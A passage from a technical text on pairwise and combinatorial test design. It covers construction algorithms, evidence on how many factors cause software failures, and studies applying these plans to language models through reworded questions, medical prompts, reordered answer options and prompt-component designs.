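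Rules that forbid some pairs of values do not always make a plan longer. Serra and colleagues start with five on/off factors, which need six tests. Forbidding one pair leaves the minimum at six, forbidding a second lowers it to five, and forbidding a third raises it back to six. To see how it can drop to five, suppose the factors are a calculator, web search, email, a calendar and memory, and that email and the calendar each work only with memory on, which forbids two pairs. The five-test plan for the first four factors has one test with all four on and four tests with only one on. Memory can be off in the tests for the calculator alone and web search alone, and on in the other three. Every permitted pair of values then occurs. Without the rules, the plan would also have to test email without memory and the calendar without memory, which would require a sixth test.

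Rules can also combine to exclude values or pairs that no single rule excludes. Czerwonka's *Pairwise Testing in Real World* gives an example in which the first value of A requires the first value of B, which requires the first value of C, which requires the *second* value of A, so the first value of A can never occur. A tester might do this by accident with an assistant if one rule requires the long prompt for the code runner, another requires low temperature for the long prompt, and a third forbids the code runner at low temperature. The code runner could then never be tested. PICT, the Microsoft tool that the paper describes, finds these implied exclusions before it builds any tests and removes the excluded pairs from the list of pairs to cover.

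### How the number of tests grows

The nine-test plan can also be used to build much larger plans. For example, 16 three-valued factors can be split into four groups of four. The first nine tests give every group the same values, taken from the four columns of the plan. This covers all value pairs for any two factors in different positions within their groups. The next nine tests give all the factors in a group the same value, and the four groups follow the plan. This covers all value pairs for any two factors from different groups. Any two factors differ in position or in group, so all pairs are covered. Both sets of nine include a test with every factor at 0, so dropping one of these duplicates leaves 17 tests for 16 factors. The same method covers 64 factors in 25 tests and 256 in 33, adding eight tests each time the number of factors quadruples.

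Cohen and colleagues give better plans, with 15 tests for 13 three-valued factors and 21 tests for 40 such factors. Changing one factor at a time would take 27 and 81 tests, respectively, and would cover only about five ninths of the pairs of values.

They also prove that a simple procedure always keeps the growth slow. Suppose that some pairs are still uncovered and every factor has *v* values. A test chosen at random contains any particular pair with probability 1/*v*², so an average test covers that fraction of the uncovered pairs, and the best test covers at least as many. A tester who always adds the best test will therefore have covered every pair of *k* factors after about

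*v*² ln( *k*(*k* − 1)*v*²/2 )

tests. The number of factors appears only inside the logarithm. The formula gives a safe upper limit and a poor estimate: for the assistant it gives 36 tests, four times the number needed. The true minimum is usually unknown. NIST notes that the two-valued pairwise case, for which there is an exact formula, is an exception.

### How software builds a plan

The proof assumes that the tester can find the best next test, which may take too long when there are many factors. AETG, a program that Cohen and colleagues built at the telephone research company Bellcore, looks for a good one instead. It starts with the value that occurs in the most uncovered pairs and puts the other factors in random order. For each factor in turn, it picks the value that forms the most new pairs with the values already chosen. It builds 50 candidate tests, keeps the best one and then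 starts on the next test in the plan. Running the whole procedure 50 times and keeping the shortest plan sometimes cuts the number of tests by another 10 to 20 per cent.

PICT also builds one test at a time, but it doesn't generate several candidates for each test and choose among them. By default, it gives the same plan every time for the same input. Microsoft has used it since 2000.

In *IPOG*, Lei, Kacker and colleagues describe an algorithm that adds one *factor* at a time. NIST's free ACTS tools use this algorithm and its variants. For pairwise coverage, it starts with every combination of two factors, here the nine combinations of template and temperature. Next comes "horizontal growth", which extends each test with the persona that covers the most new pairs. If any pairs are left over, "vertical growth" adds tests for them. The algorithm then moves on to the next factor.

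The assistant example shows how such a procedure can go wrong. Suppose the first four tests have received the novice, the expert, the sceptic and the expert, as in the table of nine. For test 5, with the long prompt and medium temperature, the novice and the sceptic would each cover two new pairs, so nothing about the test itself shows which is better. If the program picks the sceptic, it can still reproduce the persona column of the nine-test plan. If it picks the novice, the sceptic is the only persona left for the long prompt in test 6, but test 3 has already used the sceptic at high temperature. The nine tests must then leave some pair uncovered, so vertical growth has to add a tenth.

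Czerwonka gives the lengths of plans from several programs, including Jenny, another free tool:

| Factors | AETG | PICT | Jenny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with three values | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| 13 with three values | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| 100 with two values | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| 20 with ten values | 180 | 210 | 193 |

The minimum for 100 two-valued factors is ten tests. For 20 factors with ten values each, Moura mentions a plan of 155 tests, fewer than any of these programs found.

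Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SeqTG*, measured where the extra tests come from. On 100 randomly generated problems, PICT and Jenny used about 40 per cent of their tests to cover the last 10 per cent of the pairs. Early tests cover many new pairs, but the pairs left at the end rarely fit together in one test. SeqTG therefore keeps most of PICT's plan and uses integer programming, an exact optimisation method, to choose tests for the remaining pairs. On 100 large problems with forbidden combinations, its plans averaged 1,089 tests, 27 fewer than PICT's 1,116, a saving of about 2.4 per cent. The calculation typically took about an hour and a half when SeqTG kept 80 per cent of PICT's tests. When it kept 90 per cent, the calculation took about 35 seconds but saved fewer tests. If people have to judge 250 answers for each test, 27 fewer tests save them 6,750 judgements, which is well worth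 the computing time.

Even so, a program's plan may be far from the shortest. Yang and colleagues also test a mobile-network unit with four factors of four values each, one forbidden pair and one required combination of three values. Their plan has 21 tests, but the repair used above gives one with 17. It starts with a 16-test orthogonal array, labels the values so that the required combination appears, and replaces the one test that contains the forbidden pair with two others. The argument about repeats shows that 16 tests would be too few. For a small problem, it is worth looking for a known array before running a program.

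The programs are more useful when a tester has special requirements. AETG and PICT both accept "seeds", which are tests the plan must include, and count the pairs in them as covered. Seeds also let a tester keep old tests after adding a factor. Both programs can cover combinations larger than pairs for selected factors only. Myra Cohen lists a 27-test plan for eleven factors that covers every pair, and also every triple within each of three chosen groups of three factors.

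### The exact guarantee

If a listed pair of values always causes a failure, and the pass/fail rule recognises that failure, then pairwise coverage guarantees that at least one test fails. This is because some test contains the pair. The guarantee may not hold if any of these conditions is dropped.

- The pair must be *listed*. Both values have to be in the tester's table, and no rule may forbid the combination. If the trouble starts at a temperature between medium and high, the nine tests may never meet it. Myra Cohen treats the choice of factors and values as a separate and difficult problem, because two reasonable tables for the same system can lead to different plans and different results.
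- It must be a *pair*, or a single value, which is covered along with its pairs. A failure that needs three values together may escape, like the expert with the short prompt at low temperature.
- The pair must *always* cause the failure, whatever the values of the other factors. The expert meets web search only in test 4, with the long prompt and low temperature. If that pair fails in the other eight settings of template and temperature but works in this one, the plan will miss it. "Always" also covers the questions and the runs. Web search can't cause trouble if none of the test questions leads the model to search, and a failure that occurs only in some runs may not occur in the ones the tester makes.
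- The *pass/fail rule* must recognise the failure. If the judge accepts confident but wrong advice, test 4 passes however badly the assistant did.

Lei and colleagues state that if faulty interactions between at most two factors trigger all of a system's failures, a pairwise plan allows a tester to detect them all. For a language model, it is more useful to apply the condition to a single pair, because the result still holds when the model has other, more complicated failures.

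When all nine tests pass, the tester can rule out 54 possible causes, as long as "cause" has this strict meaning. A failed test does not identify the pair responsible, and one failure may hide another. Czerwonka gives the example of a routine that should reject negative numbers in either of two inputs. If a test makes both negative, the routine stops at the first, and nobody learns that the check on the second is missing. Similarly, an assistant that refuses to answer the sceptic in test 3 would hide a fault in how it uses web search at high temperature. The test fails, as guaranteed, but the tester has to run it again after fixing the refusal, because no other test combines web search with high temperature.

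## Failure records from ordinary software and the case for testing pairs

The guarantee in the last section covers failures that a single value or a pair of values always causes. Its usefulness depends on how many failures are of that kind, which is an empirical question. In 1997 Cohen and colleagues stated that in many systems the troublesome faults come from the interaction of a few parameters. In a trial that supported this, they ran AETG on modules from two releases of a Bellcore system and found faults even though the modules had already been tested. But they did not count how many factors each fault involved. Researchers at NIST did that a few years later by reading old failure reports. Kacker and colleagues describe the counts as a by-product of an effort to learn what kinds of testing would have caught the faults.

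### Counting the conditions

The first reports came from makers of medical devices recalled between 1983 and 1997 because of software problems. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn could identify the type of fault in 342 recalls, but in only 109 was the manufacturer's description detailed enough for them to judge which conditions a test would have needed to detect the failure. One device displayed the wrong message under a single condition, the use of old electrodes. A ventilator could fail under two conditions together, an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow below 2.2 litres per minute. Only three of the 109 failures needed more than two conditions. The most complex needed four: a pump had given a demand dose, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's time, and the battery was charged.

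Of the 109 usable reports, 97 per cent describe failures that one or two conditions trigger. Many of the other 233 gave the cause only as "software error". If all 233 failures had needed three or more conditions, the figure would drop to 31 per cent of the 342 recalls. That assumption is extreme, but simple failures may well be easier to describe fully, and if so the 109 reports are not a fair sample.

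In *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, Kuhn and Reilly (2002) did the same with 194 critical bugs in the Mozilla web browser and 171 bugs in the Apache web server. For example, they counted one condition, opening the window, for a browser bug that left the "subscribe" window blank until the user entered a search term. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo then added 329 error reports from a large NASA system that collects and stores scientific data. The reports came from development and integration testing and included notes on how each fault was found and resolved. A 2008 NIST article, *Practical Combinatorial Testing: Beyond Pairwise*, gives the NASA percentages.

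The table shows the percentage of failures that needed no more than the given number of conditions:

| System | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |

A pairwise plan is therefore not guaranteed to catch 3 per cent of the failures in one system and 30 per cent in another. It would catch some of these because it also covers some larger combinations.

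The benefit of testing pairs rather than single values also varies. A single condition was enough to trigger 67 per cent of the NASA failures, 42 per cent of the server's and 29 per cent of the browser's. For the assistant with four three-valued factors, three tests can cover every value, while covering every pair takes nine. The six extra tests would raise the share of failures certain to be triggered from about two thirds to 93 per cent on the NASA figures, and from 29 to 76 per cent on the browser's.

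Kuhn and Reilly also cite an experiment that ran pairwise tests instead of inferring their value from reports. It tested the Remote Agent, an expert system that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Tests of all single values and all pairs found 88 per cent of the bugs that affected whether the planner reached a correct plan, but only half of the bugs in its interface with the engine that carried out the plans. The share of bugs that pairwise tests find in one part of a system may therefore be a poor guide to the share they find in another.

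NIST now calls this pattern the "interaction rule": one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a 2008 summary of six sets of data, describes the evidence as "certainly not conclusive" but finds no failure that needed more than six factors. NIST therefore advises covering combinations of four to six factors, not just pairs. For 20 factors with ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that covering all combinations of four takes about 20,000 tests. At 250 answers per test, as in the earlier examples, that means judging five million answers, compared with 38,750 for the 155-test pairwise plan for the same factors. Someone testing a language model on this scale will seldom be able to follow NIST's advice, so the two-factor column of the table matters most.

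### Failures that nobody reported

A failure that needs five unusual conditions may never happen while anyone is watching, in which case it never enters a database. Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge that the reports don't show how thoroughly people had tested the software, and that the bugs they found may have been the easier ones. The rule could then partly reflect how people find bugs.

If so, products already in use should show more complicated failures than software still in development, because testing would have removed the simple ones. Kuhn and colleagues expected this, but the medical devices, which were finished products, had simpler failures than the three development projects. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because the devices had far less code than the browser or the NASA system and may have had simpler failures for that reason alone.

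Systems small enough to test exhaustively provide better evidence, because the results don't depend on which faults people happened to notice. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, several studies found that covering combinations of four to six factors detected every fault that exhaustive testing did. This supports the upper end of the rule but doesn't show that pairs are usually enough.

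The counts also contain errors in both directions. Server reports often listed a whole set of configuration settings when perhaps only one or two mattered, which would make a failure look more complicated than it was. In the browser reports, a single function call might count as one condition even though the function set several others.

Hindsight also makes the figures look better. Wallace and Kuhn conclude that tests of all pairs of settings could have detected 106 of the failures, but a tester would first have had to list "old electrodes" as a value and include a flow below 2.2 litres per minute. Such conditions are easy to list once someone has reported the failures. The percentages therefore describe what pairwise testing could achieve with a well-chosen list of factors and values.

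### Pairwise plans against random tests

Bach and Schroeder (2006), in *Pairwise Testing*, objected to the method's reputation as a best practice, though Bach calls combinatorial testing "one of my favorite things". They argued that pairwise testing fails when the tester picks the wrong values, can't recognise a wrong result, doesn't know how the variables interact, or gives too little attention to the combinations users choose most often.

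The first two problems affect any test plan, and a tester who knows about an important three-way interaction can add tests for it. The point about common combinations is more specific to covering arrays. In the nine-test plan, a novice with the short prompt, low temperature and no tools gets one test, the same as the rarest combination in the plan. If half of all users work under those conditions, the tester should add more questions for them, even if pair coverage doesn't require it.

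Random tests often do nearly as well as pairwise tests, which weakens the case for testing pairs. Schroeder, Bolaki and Gopu (2004), in *Comparing the fault detection effectiveness of n-way and random test suites*, ran a controlled comparison and found no significant difference in the faults detected. At least four comparisons by other researchers, published between 2001 and 2008, favoured covering arrays. Ghandehari, Czerwonka and colleagues (2014) compared the two methods on the Siemens suite, a standard set of small programs with known faults. Covering arrays did as well as random tests or better in most cases, but the advantage was smaller than one might have expected. The team included developers of both PICT and ACTS, who had no obvious reason to play down the advantage.

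Some arithmetic shows why the gap is often small. If each test chooses its values at random, *N* tests contain a particular pair of values with probability

1 − (1 − 1/*v*²)^*N*

where *v* is the number of values per factor. Nine random tests of the assistant would cover about 65 per cent of the pairs, so they would miss about 19 of the 54. With more factors, the shortest pairwise plan gets longer, and the same number of random tests covers a larger share. For 100 on/off factors, ten tests can cover every pair, and ten random tests already cover 94 per cent.

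Suppose a system has 20 factors with ten values each, its failures follow the browser's percentages, and each failure has one combination behind it. AETG's 180 tests would catch the 76 per cent of failures that involve one or two conditions. The same number of random tests would cover nearly every individual value and 84 per cent of the pairs, and that coverage would catch about 68 per cent of all failures. Both sets would also catch a few failures that involve three or more conditions. An experiment with a few dozen faults could easily miss a difference of eight points.

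The random tests leave some pairs uncovered, however, and covering them takes many more tests. With the 100 on/off factors, the expected number of uncovered pairs drops below one only after 35 random tests, whereas the shortest plan covers every pair in ten. Pairwise coverage is therefore most useful when only a few tests can be run, or when the tester must be able to say that every listed pair was tested. If many tests can be run easily and the aim is to find some bugs quickly, random selection is reasonable and takes less preparation.

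### Coverage as a predictor

Two plans can both cover every pair and still give different results. In *On Use of Coverage Metrics in Assessing Effectiveness of Combinatorial Test Designs*, Czerwonka used PICT to generate 100 plans at each strength from 1 to 5 for four Windows command-line programs. He then measured the share of each program's branches (points where the code can go one of two ways) that the tests reached. For a program that sets file attributes, the pairwise plans had 15 to 18 tests and reached between 56.5 and 60.1 per cent of the branches. The result of an experiment that compares one pairwise plan with one random plan may therefore depend partly on luck.

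Raising the strength did not always improve branch coverage. For a program that compares files, some pairwise plans of 81 tests reached 68.1 per cent of the branches, and no plan of strength 5 did better, although each had more than 3,500 tests. For a text-search program, 24 of the 100 plans of strength 3 reached fewer branches than the worst pairwise plan. Czerwonka also asks whether improvements come from the higher strength itself or only from the larger number of tests.

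A test can reach a branch without finding a fault in it. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) looked at faults directly, on a much larger scale. It scored 295,624 test plans for eight open-source projects on a range of measures that need no access to the code, then checked how well the scores correlated with the number of faults detected. Value combination coverage, the share of possible value combinations that a plan includes, was a valid predictor. Measures of how evenly the tests are spread out generally took less computation. The best measure also depended on the properties of the plans.

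The study gives good support for using coverage to choose between plans when nobody yet knows where the faults are. It also supports valuing partial coverage. A plan with 95 per cent of the pairs may be nearly as good as one with all of them, and the pairs that random tests happen to include count too. But a correlation doesn't show that covering the last few pairs is worth the extra tests, and it may partly reflect plan length, since longer plans tend to cover more combinations and find more faults.

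### Why a language model may be different

All of these results come from conventional programs, and the way such programs work probably explains the interaction rule. A programmer writes a condition such as "if the altitude is 0 and the flow is below 2.2", and the program runs certain instructions whenever the condition holds. People seldom write conditions with more than a few variables. If the instructions contain a mistake, the program fails whenever those variables meet the condition, and its other settings often make no difference.

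A language model computes each token (roughly a word) from all the text before it, so the persona, the template, the tool descriptions and the question can all affect the same token. In practice, a few of these may still matter much more than the rest. But the usual reason to expect this is that programmers write short conditions, and nobody wrote such conditions for a language model's answers.

The quality of a model's answers also changes by degrees, so "the number of factors in a failure" has a less clear meaning. Suppose an assistant answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, and each of five unfavourable conditions (such as a long prompt or a high temperature) independently lowers its accuracy by four percentage points. If the pass mark is 75 per cent, the assistant passes with any three of the conditions (78 per cent) and fails with any four (74 per cent). By the method of the failure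 records, this is a four-factor failure. If the pass mark is 83 per cent, the same assistant fails with any two conditions, which makes it a two-factor failure. The number of factors depends on the pass mark, even though the effects on accuracy just add up.

With the lower pass mark, a pairwise plan can miss the problem. If the five conditions are arranged in a circle, one test can have none of them and five more can each have a different set of three neighbours. These six tests cover all four on/off cases for every pair, and all six pass, although the assistant fails in six of the 32 possible combinations. A tester who keeps the scores would see 90 without any of the conditions and 78 with any three neighbours, which suggests that each condition lowers the score by four points and that all five together would lower it to 70. That prediction depends on the effects adding up, and a few tests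 with four or five of the conditions would check it.

Kuhn and colleagues mention two limits that matter more for language models. They expect the approach to be less effective for software whose failures depend on sequences of events, and a conversation or an agent's series of tool calls is such a sequence. They also note that most real inputs have too many possible values to list, so testers group the values into classes and assume that if one member of a class works, the others will too. This assumption is often reasonable for flow rates on the same side of a limit, but much less safe for two wordings of the same instruction.

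The failure records are still relevant to the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that fills in templates, passes requests to tools and cuts long conversations to fit. Like a browser, that code can fail on a pair of conditions, such as an accent in a file name when the code runner is on. Finding how many factors matter for the model itself requires experiments on models, including some that run every combination of a few components.

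## Reworded questions, reordered answers and solution settings

The first experiments that applied combinatorial testing to language models changed the wording of yes/no questions. In *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing*, Garn, Kampel and Leithner (2023) made each word of a question a factor and its synonyms that factor's values. They wanted to see whether a model gives the same answer however the question is worded. Kampel (2025) describes the method in detail in *Combinatorial Design Theory and Applications for Software Testing*.

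### Synonyms as values

One of the questions was "can you drink alcohol in public in denmark". The program left "can", "you" and "in" alone and found two synonyms for each of the other four words:

| drink | alcohol | public | denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| drinking | alcoholic drink | populace | kingdom of denmark |
| booze | alcoholic beverage | world | danmark |

That makes 81 possible wordings. Kampel's nine-test plan is the same as the one for template, temperature, persona and tool set, except that two values in the last column are swapped.

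The program did this for all 9,427 training questions in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions with known answers. It took synonyms from a lexical database, allowed at most three options per word (including the original), and skipped pronouns, numerals, adverbs and similar words. This produced 90,976 questions, which Garn and colleagues put to two models, T5 and an early version of Meta's LLaMA. They used keywords in each reply to class it as true, false or undefined. A test passed if the reply matched BoolQ's answer to the original question.

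| Model | Questions | Correct (%) | Undefined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | original | 2.76 | 95.64 |
| T5 | pairwise plans | 2.02 | 96.78 |
| LLaMA | original | 47.45 | 13.84 |
| LLaMA | pairwise plans | 45.75 | 15.27 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but both models were so bad at the task that this means little. The right answer is yes for about 62 per cent of the questions, so always answering yes would have beaten LLaMA easily. Kampel accepts that such results can't show whether the method is suitable for testing consistency.

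Average accuracy also doesn't measure consistency. A model that gets five of the nine wordings right for every question has the same average as one that gets all nine right for five ninths of the questions and none right for the rest, but only the second is perfectly consistent. The tester has to compare the answers within each question's plan instead.

The same three researchers have since built a free tool that handles every step from finding synonyms to collecting the answers. netidee's *KomMKonLLM* (2025), the final report to the Austrian programme that funded it, also announces a public dataset with the synonyms, the covering arrays and six models' answers. The tool still works only on yes/no questions. In their project summary, *Zusammenfassung*, Leithner, Kampel and Garn (2025) list better generation of same-meaning variants among their ideas for improvement.

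### Is it still the same question?

Only three of the nine Denmark questions keep the phrase "in public". The other six replace it with "in populace" or "in world", as in "can you booze alcohol in world in kingdom of denmark". Kampel calls the synonyms in this example reasonable, but that seems too favorable. Another example in the thesis clearly fails, because the program treated "world cup final" as three separate words and turned a question about penalties into "does the existence cup final go to punishment". If a model answers no to that question, the tester learns nothing about its consistency.

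A pairwise plan spreads such mistakes across tests. One bad synonym spoils three of the nine tests. If each of the four words has one bad synonym among its three options, at most two of the nine tests avoid all of them. Deleting the spoiled tests would also lose good pairs. It is better to check the lists of synonyms before building the plan, and then to read every finished question, since two acceptable words may not fit together. A rule can forbid such a pair, as it did for the long prompt without tools.

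Kampel suggests several remedies: keeping compound terms together, using lists written by people, forbidding some combinations, and asking the model under test for synonyms. The last ensures the model recognizes the words, but it may also produce wordings that are easy for the model, which testers don't want.

Better rewriting software produces less nonsense, but the problem remains. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used a much newer Llama model to replace words with synonyms in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. They used one rewritten version of each question and no covering array. Average accuracy across 23 models fell by 7.72 percentage points. When they changed the sentence structure but kept the words, it fell by only 1.64 points. They conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract linguistic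 competence.

A simpler explanation for part of the fall may be that the rewriting removed terms the questions were meant to test. In one of their examples, the correct answer to a question about Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", despite instructions to preserve technical terms. The original question tests whether the model knows what Maslow's theory is called, and the new one no longer contains the name. Larger models also lost more accuracy on MMLU than smaller ones, as one would expect if the rewriting removed terms that only the stronger models knew. On a reading test where the rewriter had to leave the answer phrase untouched, larger models tended to lose less. The two tasks differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence, but it would be worth having people check a sample of the rewritten questions.

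A tester can avoid much of this by treating the whole wording as one factor whose values are a few checked paraphrases. The plan then pairs each paraphrase with each persona and each tool set, but it no longer covers every pair of synonyms. As *M³-Test* (2026) notes for questions about images, the choice of factors determines what the coverage guarantees.

### Prompts for a medical diagnosis

Perko, Nica and Wotawa (2024), in *Using Combinatorial Testing for Prompt Engineering of LLMs in Medicine*, varied whole phrases instead of single words. Their prompts to GPT-4o had four factors:

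- four ways of introducing the symptoms, including no introduction
- six requests, from no specific request to "the ten most likely diagnoses"
- whether to mention that the diagnosis should take age and gender into account
- four constraints on the answer: none, concise, detailed, or under 100 words

These make 192 combinations. The pairwise plan has 24 tests, the fewest possible.

Perko and colleagues tried the plan on one case, a woman with fluid discharge and a firm, painless lump in the breast. They compared GPT-4o's answers with three diagnoses from the symptom checker of NetDoktor, a health website: breast cancer, a cyst and mastopathy (a benign change in breast tissue). A prompt scored one point for each of the three that appeared in the answer. One prompt scored three, 15 scored two and eight scored one. Sorting the scores by request shows where most of the variation came from:

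| Request | Scores in the four tests |
|---|---|
| none | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| a probable diagnosis | 1, 2, 2, 1 |
| a differential diagnosis | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| an emergency diagnosis | 1, 2, 1, 2 |
| the three most likely diagnoses | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| the ten most likely diagnoses | 2, 2, 3, 2 |

In Perko and colleagues' results, the only prompt with full marks asked for ten diagnoses, and the scoring didn't penalize wrong ones. A model that follows a request for a single diagnosis can't score more than one. They take the results as a sign of how much depends on a well-formulated prompt. But these requests are different tasks, so a difference between their scores isn't evidence that the model is inconsistent. The tester should either keep the request fixed or write a separate pass/fail rule for each request.

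The word limit is a better test, because anyone can count words. Six of the prompts asked for fewer than 100 words, and GPT-4o went over the limit on one of them, which also asked for ten diagnoses. This looks like an interaction between two factors, since ten diagnoses are hard to fit into 100 words. But that prompt was also the only one to combine the limit with the introduction "list of symptoms", so we can't tell from the plan alone which pair was responsible. A follow-up prompt with the same limit and request but a different introduction would help settle this.

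Perko and colleagues would run all 24 prompts on every case rather than include the symptoms as a factor in the plan. This makes the prompts easy to compare but gets expensive. They estimated that running the 24 prompts on a collection of 134,530 cases would cost about $25,800 in 2024 prices, compared with $206,000 for all 192 prompts.

### Choosing the settings of an application

A pairwise plan can also help a developer choose good settings. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2024), in *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution*, consider an application that summarises computer code. Its factors include which of three models is used, the temperature, the maximum answer length and five variations in the prompt. Other factors are whether the comments in the code are up to date, whether the model sees them, and whether the application checks them first. There are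 about 200,000 combinations, and a plan of 12 of them covers every pair.

A person reads each summary and marks it good or bad, which serves as the pass/fail rule. Ackerman and colleagues propose 30 pieces of code per combination and allow five minutes for each summary. At that rate, the 12 tests require 30 hours of reading, and the full factorial requires half a million hours.

The paper's scores are all simulated, so they don't show which settings work well, but they do show how hard the choice would be. In one simulated plan, the best combination had 30 good summaries out of 30 and the second best had 29, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The best of the 200,000 combinations may also not be in the plan. Estimating the effect of each setting, which makes it possible to predict results for untested combinations, took many more tests. These came from 20 pairwise plans,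 which together contained 265 different combinations.

The paper doesn't point out that its analysis of the simulated data also produced false positives. Each combination received a random average quality unrelated to its settings, so no factor had any real effect. Yet the analysis found statistically significant effects for nine of the 15 factors, when chance should produce about one. The likely reason is that it treated the 30 scores for each combination as independent evidence about the settings, although all 30 shared the same random quality. A developer who followed this analysis might choose a model or temperature based on random variation. More summaries per combination would not fix this. The analysis has to allow for differences between combinations that the listed factors don't explain, and it needs enough combinations to estimate those differences.

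### Reordering the answers

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question usually preserves its meaning, which rewording the question may not. An option that refers to others, such as "both A and B", is an exception. Four options have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders.

A *sequence covering array* of strength *t* is a list of orderings in which every ordered selection of *t* options appears in that order at least once, possibly with other options in between. For pairs, two orderings are enough, such as ABCD and DCBA, because reversing a list swaps the order of every pair. This works for any number of options.

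For triples, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ordered selections. Each order of four options contains four of them, one for each option left out, so at least six orders are necessary. These six are enough, and each ordered triple occurs exactly once:

ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA, DACB

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) used these six orders and the original to test GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, on questions from eight MMLU subjects. A question passed if the model chose the same option in all seven orders, whether or not that option was correct. Of 1,465 questions, 678 (46 per cent) failed. The failure rate ranged from 21 per cent in marketing to 98 per cent in algebra. In the original order, the model got only 21 of 100 algebra questions right, fewer than expected from guessing, and a model that guesses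 will seldom pick the same option seven times.

For four of the subjects, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also ran all 24 orders:

| Subject | Questions that failed with the six orders | Share of the failures found with all orders |
|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | 29 | 78% |
| College computer science | 77 | 88% |
| Algebra | 98 | 100% |
| Business ethics | 63 | 90% |

The smaller plan led to the same overall conclusion, that the model's answers depend heavily on the order of the options, and produced the same ranking of the four subjects. It was less reliable for single questions. In business ethics, 37 of the 100 questions passed the smaller plan but only 30 passed when all the orders were tested, so seven of the 37 were not robust.

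Chandrasekaran and colleagues also counted questions on which at least half of the reordered versions changed the answer. By this measure, the six orders flagged slightly more questions than the full set, which the researchers describe as marginally better performance. But six orders can only estimate the share of all orders that change the answer, while the full set gives the actual share, so the extra questions are more likely to be estimation errors than questions the full set missed.

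It is also unclear how much the covering array contributed, because the study didn't try six randomly chosen orders. If eight of a question's 23 reordered versions change the answer, six chosen at random will include at least one of those eight 95 per cent of the time.

Some of the failures may have had nothing to do with order. Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes answered differently when they repeated a question with the options in the same order. Suppose each reordered version has a 2 per cent chance of getting a different answer because of this inconsistency. Then 11 per cent of questions would fail with six versions and 37 per cent with 23, even if order had no effect. The full set is therefore an imperfect standard for judging the smaller one. The study suggests that test plans for language models may need to cover each combination more than once.

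The six orders cover every ordered triple, but they don't put every option in every position. This matters because earlier studies, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite, found that models prefer certain positions in the list. Even with the original order included, A and D are never third and C is never second. Adding BCAD and ABDC would fill these gaps. A tester who cares mainly about positions could use four orders, ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, which put every option in every position and also cover every ordered pair.

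## Fifteen prompt components, three in each prompt

The medical prompts in the last section took one option from each of four lists. Developers also build prompts by adding optional instructions, such as a request to think step by step, and want to know which ones to keep. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, tested 15 such components on arithmetic problems, with exactly three in every prompt. Their reasons for keeping the number small are that models reason less well when a prompt gets long and follow instructions less reliably when there are many at once.

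With three components in each prompt, a Steiner triple system is the ideal plan, because its 35 prompts include every pair of the 15 components exactly once. Xie and colleagues were limited to 21 prompts. They also wanted to estimate how many percentage points each component adds to or subtracts from the model's score, rather than to find failures, and a plan that is good for one purpose may be poor for the other.

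### Balanced and nearly balanced plans

Xie and colleagues call a plan *fully balanced* if every component occurs in the same number of prompts and every pair of components occurs together in the same number of prompts. With *n* prompts, *p* components and *k* components per prompt, those two numbers must be

*nk*/*p* and *nk*(*k* − 1)/(*p*(*p* − 1)).

When each of *n* prompts contains three of the 15 components, full balance means that each component appears in *n*/5 prompts and each pair in *n*/35, so *n* must be a multiple of 35. Xie and colleagues prove that a plan is fully balanced exactly when its prompts form a balanced incomplete block design, the kind of plan that Yates introduced for crop trials. The proof is short because the two definitions require the same counts. A Steiner triple system is the case in which each pair occurs once, so it is the smallest fully balanced plan here.

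The two kinds of experiment still produce different data. In the farm trial, the experimenter weighs three separate harvests on each farm, so seven farms give 21 measurements. A prompt with three instructions gives a single score, and the tester has to work out how much each instruction contributed to it.

With 21 prompts, full balance is impossible. The prompts have 63 places for components, and 63 divided by 15 is 4.2, so the components cannot all appear equally often. The prompts also cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs, so at least 42 pairs never appear in any prompt.

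For such cases Xie and colleagues define a *nearly balanced* plan. The number of prompts containing each component may vary by at most one across the components. For any given component, the number of prompts it shares with each of the others may also vary by at most one. Their example has six components, A to F, and seven prompts: ABC, ADE, ADF, BDE, BEF, CDF and CEF. A, B and C occur three times each, and D, E and F four times each. Six of the 15 pairs occur twice and the other nine once.

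A solution to Kirkman's schoolgirl problem gives a nearly balanced plan for 15 components and 21 prompts. The five groups from each of four days make 20 prompts, in which every component occurs four times. One group from the fifth day makes the 21st prompt. No pair occurs twice, so the plan covers 63 different pairs, the most that 21 prompts can cover.

For most other sizes nobody knows a general construction, so Xie and colleagues search by computer. Their program starts with random prompts of three components and scores the plan by

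(*w*₁/*p*) Σ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)² + (*w*₂/C(*p*, 2)) Σ(*λ*ᵢⱼ − *λ̄*)².

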